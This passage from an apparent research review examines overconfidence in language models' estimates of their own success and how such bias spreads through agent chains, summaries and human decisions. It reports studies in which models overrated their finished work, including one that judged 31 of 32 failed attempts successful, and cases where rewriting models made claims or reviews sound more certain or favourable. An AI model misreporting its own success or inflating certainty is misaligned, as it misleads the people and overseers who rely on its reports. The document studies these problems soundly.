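The first question is whether each model accepted contracts when its success estimate was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The researchers grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, found the threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group, and counted the choices that fit. Nearly all did, for every model. This is good evidence that choices and estimates are related, but it is a little weaker than it looks. A model that accepts 95% of its contracts will fit a very low threshold at least 95% of the time, whatever its estimates are. Each model also wrote its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so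 it may have chosen the answer that matched the estimate.

The second check fits a utility function, which describes how much a model's choices imply that it values each level of profit. Let u(*w*) be the value of a total profit of *w* dollars and *p* the model's threshold at that profit. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally good:

*p* × u(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × u(*w* − 1) = u(*w*)

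With u(0) set to 0 and u(1) set to 1, this equation gives all the other values. Every fitted function rose with profit, as it should for a rational decision maker. But the equation can be rearranged:

u(*w* + 1) − u(*w*) = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [u(*w*) − u(*w* − 1)]

The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the function increases regardless of the model's behavior. The second check therefore could not have failed, and only the first provides evidence of rationality.

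The fitted functions also showed risk aversion for every model at every level of profit. In this equation, risk aversion means a threshold above 50%. At a constant threshold of 80%, each extra dollar is worth a quarter of the one before, so the fifth dollar is worth 1/256 of the first. That would be a very strange way to value money, and a high threshold has other possible explanations. The prompt included instructions to decline any contract the models were not confident about, and to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. A model that corrected for its own inflated estimates would also look risk-averse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic choices depended on how the options were presented, so a utility function fitted to one prompt may not describe the same model under another.

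The main finding still holds. Several models accepted contracts that they had rated above their threshold but could not fulfil, and those that raised their threshold earned more. The choice of tasks slightly exaggerates the overconfidence, since 58% of the tasks in the two pools were solvable but only 50% of the contracts were. However, in a separate experiment, every model also overestimated its success on the full benchmark of 1,140 tasks.

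A larger limitation is that Barkan and colleagues tested models with hidden reasoning switched off, while most agents now reason before they act. They had to switch it off because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its estimate. The models are also at least a year old.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let the estimating model investigate before giving an estimate. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually affect several files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the project's files but not run or change any code. Before the work, it had only the task description and the files. During the work, it also had a record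 of the steps so far, and afterwards it had the finished change.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
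| After the work, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Estimates made after the work were 38, 55 and 34 points too high. Nothing in this experiment depended on the estimates, so it measured their bias but not how that bias affects actions. Under ordinary review, 72% of the estimates for failed changes were 70% or higher, so a company that automatically accepted every change rated at 70% or more would have let most of the failures through.

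The estimates fell during the work on 97% of tasks with Claude and 71% with GPT, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". These drops did little to identify failing runs. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within about 5 points of each other, and Claude's fell slightly more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). A rule that stopped any run rated below 30% would have stopped many of Claude's runs late in the work, including ones that would have succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

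Other agents have stayed confident or become more confident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a Qwen model halfway through long web searches estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but it succeeded 31% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work.

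#### Searching for bugs

For the last kind of review in the table, the prompt told the reviewing agent to search for bugs and then estimate the chance of success, rather than asking whether the change was correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that failed. The bug-finding reviewer gave the same change 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

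This prompt lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. It also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The cost per task more than doubled, from $0.23 to $0.52.

With actual success rates this low, any prompt that lowers a model's estimates will improve its calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on changes that worked and on changes that failed. GPT's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points on the changes that worked and 12 on those that failed. The other two models' estimates fell more on the failures. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests the search found some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

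For GPT, simple rescaling worked better than the new prompt. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the stated estimates to the outcomes, and reduced the ECE of the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01. An ECE this low suggests that they fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks, since chance alone moves the success rate on 100 tasks by about 5 points. Rescaling with a rising curve does not change the AUROC, so GPT's would have stayed at 0.58.

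An AUROC of 0.58 means that GPT's scores separate good changes from bad ones only slightly better than chance. If the scores for the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, rescaling them to be well calibrated would put nearly all the estimates between about 23% and 49%. A gate with a 60% threshold, which lets most failures through without rescaling, would then send nearly every change to a person. This is safer but saves almost no work.

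#### Three models agreeing

Asking several models may not catch errors, because the models can all be overconfident about the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues counted an estimate above 50% before the work as a prediction of success. All three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, mostly because all of them nearly always predicted success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. (This is lower than any model's success rate, probably because a shared prediction counted as right only if it was right for all three.) With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right.

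Models seem to be overconfident about other models' work as well as their own. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's changes higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Each model's estimates were too high on average, both for its own code and for the other's.

The study is too small for finer comparisons, with only 22 successes for Gemini, 27 for Claude and 35 for GPT in 100 tasks. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards. GPT scored 0.62 before and 0.58 after, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70). The large bias is therefore well established for these tasks, but the evidence that seeing the finished work makes estimates worse is only suggestive.

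### Small and large models on terminal tasks

More recent experiments find that newer models err in the same direction. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested two models with 9 billion parameters each and a larger one, GLM-5.2, with 744 billion. The tasks involved typing commands into a terminal, for example to configure a system or repair a program. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone and then attempted the task up to 32 times, which gave a fairly good measure of its actual chance.

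| Model | TBLite: actual | TBLite: estimated | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The overestimates were 13 and 15 points for GLM-5.2, 22 and 24 for Tmax-9B, and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. The estimated rates in the table are the actual rates plus these figures. The small models were more overconfident mainly because they failed more often. On TBLite, the three models' estimates were within 9 points of each other, while their success rates differed by up to 31. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, succeeded 13 points more often than the original on TBLite, and its estimate was 3 points lower.

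Biased estimates can lead software to choose the wrong model when it sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. On a task about login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, so a program that compared their estimates would have picked Qwen3.5-9B, the cheaper model. But GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

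A model that estimates its chance of success sensibly before a task can still misjudge the results afterwards. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance of success and succeeded in one of 32 attempts. When it then judged the finished attempts, it rated 31 of them as successful.

GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison, so the study cannot show how overconfidence changes with model size in general. GLM-5.2 has public weights and is not one of the strongest commercial models.

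### A frontier model chooses its own problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics that uses calculus to study shapes. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures that it was at least 50% confident of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each, then spent almost three weeks trying to prove or disprove them, with web access and several copies working in parallel.

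Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five that were badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, and Khaitan and colleagues checked the proofs by computer. That is a remarkable result for open problems, but the estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time would have been, with a Brier score of 0.351 against 0.25.

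The model's estimates were more useful for setting priorities than for predicting success, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the highest-rated problems, but the percentages would be a poor basis for promising results. The ranking rests on only nine successes, however, and some problems had similar solutions.

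Part of the gap arises because the model kept only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more, which favours overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. The model's high estimates, which are the ones that matter for an agent that picks its own tasks, were far too high. The experiment does not show how the model would rate conjectures that someone else had chosen.

The same problem appears in a chess variant in which each side can secretly change which piece is royal. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models choose a move each turn and give probabilities for the location of the opponent's royal piece. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of those pieces was royal. This is an extreme result from one small model, and it also partly reflects selection, because pieces that are easy to capture are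 less likely to be royal. The model may also have had other reasons for a capture. But checking its average estimate over all pieces could easily miss an error concentrated in the moves it made.

Although recent agents are too optimistic about some things, they tend to overestimate how long a task will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked coding agents for time estimates, and most were too high. In one early test, GPT-5.5 expected to need 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to overestimate. People usually underestimate how long tasks will take.

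### Do stated probabilities drive the choices?

Biased estimates would matter less if a model's stated probability had little to do with its actions. In the contract experiment the two went together, but the model gave both in the same short reply. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of an illness. In a fresh conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They tested 16 combinations, pairing four medical problems with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

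If a model's stated probability contained everything it had worked out about the patient, its decision would add no information about who is really ill. The decision did add information in all 16 combinations, so the models' decisions reflected evidence that their stated probabilities left out. The amount was usually small. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

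The decisions should also move towards diagnosing the illness as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with this but too weak to confirm it. In the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, the decisions at some point moved away from diagnosing it as the probability rose.

Neither test can detect a consistent bias, since adding 10 points to every stated probability would not change either result. The tests therefore leave open whether a model bases its decisions on the inflated number. If it does, correcting the number could improve its choices. If it decides on some better basis, the correction would help only the people and programs that read the number.

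*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether one hidden number per case can predict all of a model's answers about that case. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. They gave models 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the prediction of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 separate prompts to ask for a probability, a rating or a decision. The hidden number predicted the answers well for the strongest models and poorly for the weakest. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

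Some of the prompts also set a decision threshold, in one of three equivalent ways. For a threshold of 20%, for example, the prompt could:

- tell the model to act if the probability is above 20%
- say that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm
- offer a bet that wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it does not

Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability at which each model switched from one choice to the other. The strongest of the three models they show, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched close to the threshold it had been given, regardless of how the prompt expressed it. Weaker models switched at different points across the three versions of the prompt, and often bet only at a higher probability.

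These switching points are measured on the scale of the model's own stated probabilities. So if GPT-5.6 Terra's stated risks are 10 percentage points too low and it is told to act above 20%, it will tend to make the same mistakes as the user in the protection example. The more closely a model follows instructions, the more consistently its bias carries over into its decisions. With a weaker model, the effect of the same bias would depend on whether the prompt described a threshold, a cost or a bet.

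These results come from single questions about the outside world, not about the models' own chances of success. The link between estimate and choice may be looser in long tasks. The probability can also change from one run to the next. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. If a program gets the estimate from one run and the decision from another, the two may therefore not match.

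In some settings, models clearly don't act on their beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a simple maze with walls, a key and a door. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. They also used the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was, and compared its move with the best move from that position. The value lost by choosing a worse move fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap in strategic games, including for beliefs the models had stated. Joshi cites research in which models' bets and tool use often contradicted the confidence they had stated separately.

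The maze results suggest that reasoning makes a model's actions depend more closely on the information it has. If that also holds for success estimates, a reasoning agent might follow its estimates at least as consistently as the models in the contract experiment, which had to answer without reasoning. But this is a guess based on one small model in a very different task.

A direct test would correct a model's estimate of its own success, show it the corrected figure before it decides, and leave everything else the same. None of these experiments did that. Barkan and colleagues came closest by telling the models about their past failures, but the feedback could have affected both the estimates and the threshold. For Sonnet 3.5, most of the improvement seems to have come from the threshold.

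## Why a bias goes unnoticed: lost doubt and missing outcomes

A company can check whether a model's estimates are too high by keeping them and comparing them with what happened. But people and programs often pass on a conclusion without the probability behind it. The company also never sees many of the outcomes, or sees them only after the forecast has influenced them.

### From 60% to a line in the budget

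Suppose a model gives a project a 60% chance of success and adds that the evidence is thin. The estimate then goes through three hand-offs:

| Document | Wording | Probability a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | "60%, but the evidence is thin" | 60% |
| Analyst's summary | "likely to succeed" | somewhere above 50% |
| Committee paper | "viable" | none |
| Budget | revenue of 100 | 100%, by implication |

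Each change of wording is small, but the budget ends up including the full return of 100, when a 60% chance justifies only 60. Ten such projects add 1,000 to the budget when the estimates imply 600. If the estimates are also 10 points too high, the projects will return 500 on average. The hand-offs then account for 400 of the shortfall and the bias in the estimates for 100. Anyone who investigates later with only the budget and the committee paper can't separate the two, because "viable" isn't a probability they can check against outcomes.

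Language models now do much of this rewording, and most of them make claims sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. They used another model to judge which version sounded more certain, and its judgements were closer to the human average than a typical reader's were. For example, one radiology report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

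Depending on the model and the task, 12.5% to 75% of the rewritten sentences differed in certainty from the originals. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often on the radiology reports. Repeated paraphrasing made the radiology results worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

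Changing "will probably fail" to "will fail" makes a claim more certain and more pessimistic. Rewording of this kind pushes probabilities away from 50%, as in the invented Model B. It makes a document more optimistic overall only when most of the claims are favourable, as they tend to be in a project proposal.

Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve the certainty of the original. With this instruction, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewritten scientific findings still differed in certainty from the originals.

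In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found a different pattern when they passed texts through much longer chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next. Texts that started with different degrees of certainty converged on moderate confidence, so a tentative claim and a firm one could end up sounding alike. On average, about nine of the 26 details in a short news article survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while hedges and supporting details disappeared early. Asking the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader recovered almost nothing. People still rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals.

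The two studies may differ because one asked for a paraphrase, which should keep everything, and the other asked for "the important parts", which invites cuts. Hedges may not look important enough to keep. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), for example, reports that when models condensed transcripts of Japanese medical videos, the hedges they dropped were mainly conversational. Training may also contribute. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models prioritized helpful, decisive answers over expressing uncertainty.

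### Confidence laundering

Doubt can also disappear without any rewording, when one program passes only its choice to the next. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that chooses one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%, but it sends the same query both times. The next program receives only the query, so it can't distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for this result, in which a shaky decision arrives in a tidy format and looks more reliable than it was.

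They tested how much of the doubt a later stage could recover. Qwen-1.5B, a small model, answered each question 20 times with the help of web search. If its answers had many different meanings, the researchers classed the model as uncertain about that question. A second program then had to tell the uncertain cases from the others, using one of four kinds of hand-off:

| What the second program received | AUROC |
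|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal activity | 0.874 |

The answer alone was only slightly better than guessing (0.5). The written description helped more than the number, perhaps because it could include the source of the doubt, such as conflicting search results. The internal data worked best, but a company that uses a commercial model normally can't access them.

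The experiment used one small model and one set of questions. It measured whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were right, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. Even a perfect hand-off would not correct a biased estimate, since a 70% that should have been 60% would still be 10 percentage points too high. But if the number is preserved, somebody can compare it with the outcome later.

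Some researchers try to calculate the doubt that each stage inherits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use this formula when an agent receives one message:

risk of error = 1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − acceptance × inherited risk)

Acceptance is the probability that an agent adopts a wrong message instead of challenging it. If an agent has a 10% risk of making its own mistake, the message it receives has a 30% risk of being wrong, and acceptance is 80%, then the risk that its output is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3), or about 32%. The method improved the detection of wrong outputs in most tests. But it takes these risks from the models' own confidence, which may be biased. If the true risks were 20% and 40%, the output's risk would be about 46%, so underestimating each by 10 points would make the estimate 14 points too low after a single hand-off.

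Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that in this formula a riskier message can never lower the estimated risk of the output, even though the receiving agent sometimes corrects a wrong message. An agent can also overturn a right answer. Their alternative learns separate effects for right and wrong messages, but only from cases with known answers, which forecasts often lack.

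### False figures in a chain of agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies a chain of four agents. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews the report without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 false figures after the first stage, such as a cost of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. They then asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims, also without the filings. It caught 72% of the false figures right after the first stage but only 51% in the final report, where a wrong cost might have become a growth rate and then a sentence about supply problems.

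They then added a program that compared the figures with the correct ones, and varied where it ran:

| Where the program checked | False figures that survived | Reports free of false figures | Quality of the reports (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| After the last stage only | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At every hand-off | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether there is one, but their comparison also varied what the checks could do. The earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could flag a false figure but not correct it. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better.

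The results of the individual checks are better evidence for checking early. The first check caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three together caught 76.9%. However, in 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the false figure disappeared but the next agent failed to use the right one, which left a gap in the report.

Finding an error is easier than fixing it when nobody supplies the right answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had models revise their answers to mathematics and science questions, either by reviewing their own work or by debating with copies of themselves. In each of the 14 combinations of model, test and method they compared, between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong. They counted every change as a detected error, though some may have been accidental. Revision could still help, because the models rarely changed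 an answer that had been right. On a mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's new answers were wrong, but its accuracy rose from 37% to 45%.

A biased probability is easier to improve than a wrong answer when the reviewer knows the direction of the bias. If a model estimates 70% and the right figure is 60%, lowering the estimate to anything between 50% and 70% makes it more accurate. A reviewer who guesses the direction wrong and raises the estimate makes it less accurate.

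Longer chains don't always preserve errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), three models took turns revising an answer about a topic such as vaccines or black holes. The score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it had more information than the agents in the financial pipeline. The order of the models may also explain part of the fall in unsupported claims. The average scores for GPT-5.3 and Llama 3 exactly match those for the first and third positions, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always last.

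Most of these experiments tracked false facts, and none tracked a biased probability from a forecast to a decision. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found losses at hand-offs for all six models it tested, but those agents were also passing on knowledge, not probabilities. Probabilities are harder to check than facts because a program can compare a cost with a company's filing, but no document contains the true chance that a project will succeed. A check at the first hand-off could confirm that "likely" still means 60%, but not that 60% was right.

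Two findings probably do carry over. Later stages depend on what they receive, so a number that drops out early is hard to recover, and plausible errors are hard to notice. The models that Singh and Pawar tested caught fewer of the false dollar amounts than of the false percentages, apparently because more of the amounts were plausible. An estimate of 70% in place of 60% would look plausible to almost any reader, and to another model with the same bias.

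### Summaries that changed what people would buy

A summary can change whether a text sounds favourable as well as how certain it sounds. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, language models changed the sentiment of the reviews they summarised in 26.5% of cases. In the same study, 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

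The researchers chose reviews whose framing the models had changed drastically, for example from negative to positive. The 32-point difference therefore shows how much a distorted summary can matter, not how much an average summary does. The study also measured only what people said they would buy.

The 26.5% counts changes in either direction. The published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), gives an average of 26.42% across all the models. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives 21.86%, averaged over product reviews and news interviews, so the later figure may also cover both.

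The earlier version also reports the direction of the changes. GPT-3.5's summaries were more favourable than the product review in 7.9% of cases and less favourable in 8.1%. For Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the figures were 10.7% and 23.8%. The review summaries therefore did not generally lean positive. All the models in the study were old or fairly small, so newer ones may behave differently.

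If one model's summary makes the evidence look better than it is, a second model that relies on the summary may overestimate the chance of success, even if it has no bias of its own. Someone who checks only the second model would miss the cause.

### Rejected projects have no outcomes

Even if a company kept every estimate intact, its record would still be missing outcomes, since it learns whether a project succeeds only if it funds the project. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because past decisions select which cases get an outcome, or label.

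Take 100 projects that each have a 70% chance of success, cost 60 and return 100 if they succeed. A model estimates 70% for the 50 projects in familiar industries but only 50% for the other 50. The company funds projects with estimates of at least 60%, so it funds only the first 50, and about 35 succeed, as forecast. The mean signed error on the company's record is about zero, although the estimates for all 100 projects were 10 points too low on average. Each rejected project would have earned 10 on average, so the company missed about 500 in profit, with no sign of the error in its record.

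An optimistic error of the same size would show up in the results. If the projects in unfamiliar industries had only a 50% chance and the model rated them at 70%, the company would fund all 100, and about 60 would succeed instead of the expected 70.

A pessimistic tilt that affects every project equally is easier to notice, because the funded projects will succeed more often than forecast unless the optimizer's curse cancels the difference. In the earlier example of 100 projects with noisy estimates, the 20 projects with the highest estimates averaged about 70%, but their true chances of success averaged 60%. If every estimate were 10 points lower, the company would still choose the same 20 projects. It would expect 12 successes and get about 12, so a model with a 10-point pessimistic tilt would appear unbiased. An unbiased model would appear 10 points too optimistic, and a company that lowered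 its estimates to correct this would introduce a pessimistic tilt that its records wouldn't show.

When a model estimates risk, the missing outcomes are usually from cases where someone acted to prevent the harm. If the model overestimates the risk of a fire and the owner removes the hazard, no fire happens. The same would be true after a correct warning, so the owner can't tell whether the estimate was too pessimistic. If the model underestimates the risk and the owner does nothing, the fires that follow reveal the error.

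This can reverse depending on who reports mistakes. ChatGPT's age gate mistakenly restricts some adults, who have a reason to correct the error with a selfie. Teenagers whom the model takes for adults have no such reason, so OpenAI will hear more about adults it has wrongly restricted than about teenagers it has missed.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even when an outcome arrives, the forecast may have helped to cause it. Researchers call this performative prediction.

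Suppose a company has 100 projects, each with a 60% chance of success with an ordinary team. A model rates them all at 70%, which encourages the manager to add engineers, and the extra engineers raise each project's chance to 70%. About 70 projects succeed, so the model looks well calibrated, although its estimates were 10 points too high for the projects as they stood. If an ordinary team costs 60 per project, the extra engineers cost 15, and a success returns 100, the company loses 5 per project on average instead of breaking even.

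The same process can hide a pessimistic bias. If the model had rated the projects at 50% and the manager had given them weaker teams, their chances might have fallen to 50%, and that forecast would also have come true. Calibration can't show which forecast was more useful, because both match the outcomes they helped to bring about. But a company with a 60% threshold would have rejected the projects rated at 50% and never seen their outcomes, so in its records a self-fulfilling forecast is more likely to hide optimism than pessimism.

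Warnings often make the predicted event less likely. Suppose the risk of a security breach is 30% without new safeguards and 20% with them. A model estimates the risk without safeguards at 20%, which prompts a company to install them. Across 100 such companies, about 20 still suffer a breach, so the model appears to be right although it underestimated the original risk by 10 percentage points. A model that correctly estimated 30% would prompt the same safeguards and then appear to have overestimated the risk.

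Even a partial effect can make the bias much harder to detect. If the extra engineers raised the projects' chances only to 65%, the record would show a bias of 5 points instead of 10.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Chance alone makes the success rate vary. The observed share of successes among *n* independent projects, each with a chance *p* of success, has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 200 projects with a 50% chance each, that is 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between forecasts and results would not be unusual.

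Statisticians usually ask for a test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time and has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect of the specified size in four cases out of five. For a tilt of size *d*, the number of outcomes this takes is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Near 50%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so detecting a 10-point tilt requires 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 outcomes.

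| Size of tilt | Outcomes needed near 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 50 |
| 10 points | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 800 |
| 2 points | about 4,900 |
| 1 point | about 19,600 |

Detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many outcomes. A tilt of the same size in percentage points takes fewer outcomes to detect when the forecasts are further from 50%, because their results vary less. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about 130 outcomes are enough to detect a 10-point tilt. But small risks still require large samples, and it takes roughly 1,000 cases to detect that a model puts a 2% risk at 1%.

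These figures are correct only if the outcomes are independent. Projects launched in the same year share the same economy and may fail together. If the projects come in batches of 20 and any two outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The company would then need about 570 outcomes to detect a 10-point tilt.

Samples of this size are available where outcomes are known quickly. Software tests show within minutes whether a coding agent has succeeded. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied overestimated their chances of success by more than 30 points, so 100 tasks were more than enough to detect the bias. The 568 resolved questions in Spiro's study were enough to detect a bias of about 6 points. With the 99 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a bot's bias would have had to be about 14 points for a test to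 have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A company that funds 20 projects a year would need ten years to collect 200 outcomes and 40 years to collect 800. If it funds one in four proposals, it would have to consider 800 proposals to get 200 outcomes. The outcomes also come late, because a product launch or a drug trial can take years to succeed or fail.

The model will probably have changed long before then. Several flagship models in OptimismBench (2026) already have successors. If the company switches to a new version every six months, it funds only ten projects using each one, and with ten outcomes it would miss a 10-point tilt at least nine times out of ten. If each project takes two years, the company will be using its fifth version when the results for the first come in.

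Combining outcomes from several model versions gives a larger sample, but it tests only their average bias, so opposite biases in successive versions would cancel out. Changing the prompt can cause the same problem even when the model stays the same, because the wording of the question also affects the estimates.

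## How much of a model's bias people absorb

The person who receives a model's estimate in an advisory pipeline usually has an opinion too. If that person knows nothing about the model's bias and never sees the outcomes, the bias that reaches the decision depends on how far the advice moves the person's own estimate. Psychologists call this the weight on advice, *w*:

final estimate = own estimate + *w* × (advice − own estimate)

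A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it. Suppose a manager with a 60% threshold for funding projects initially gives a project a 55% chance of success and puts a weight of 0.4 on the model's estimate. If the model estimates 65%, the manager ends up at 59% and rejects the project. If the model is 10 points too high and estimates 75%, the manager ends up at 63% and funds it. The 10-point bias raises the final estimate by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, whatever the initial estimate was.

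The manager's own bias also counts, with a weight of 1 − *w*:

final bias = (1 − *w*) × own bias + *w* × bias of the advice

If the manager and the model are both 10 points too optimistic, the final estimate is 10 points too high. If the manager is instead 10 points too pessimistic, the final estimate is only 2 points too low, because the model's optimism offsets most of the manager's pessimism. Giving advice little weight therefore protects people well only if their own estimates don't lean the same way as the model's.

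The formula requires a person's own first estimate, but many people ask a model because they don't have one. They may adopt the model's answer and so absorb all of its bias. Most of the experiments below asked people for their own estimate before showing them the advice, so the results may understate how much bias people without a first estimate absorb.

### Whether people use advice, and how far they move

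An average weight of 0.4 rarely means that everyone moves 40% of the way towards the advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) asked 436 people to date paintings, recognise cities, spot sarcasm or guess incomes. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw advice and could then move the marker. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but got no feedback on individual questions. The advice came from the average answers of about 50 other people, although half of the participants saw it labelled as an AI's.

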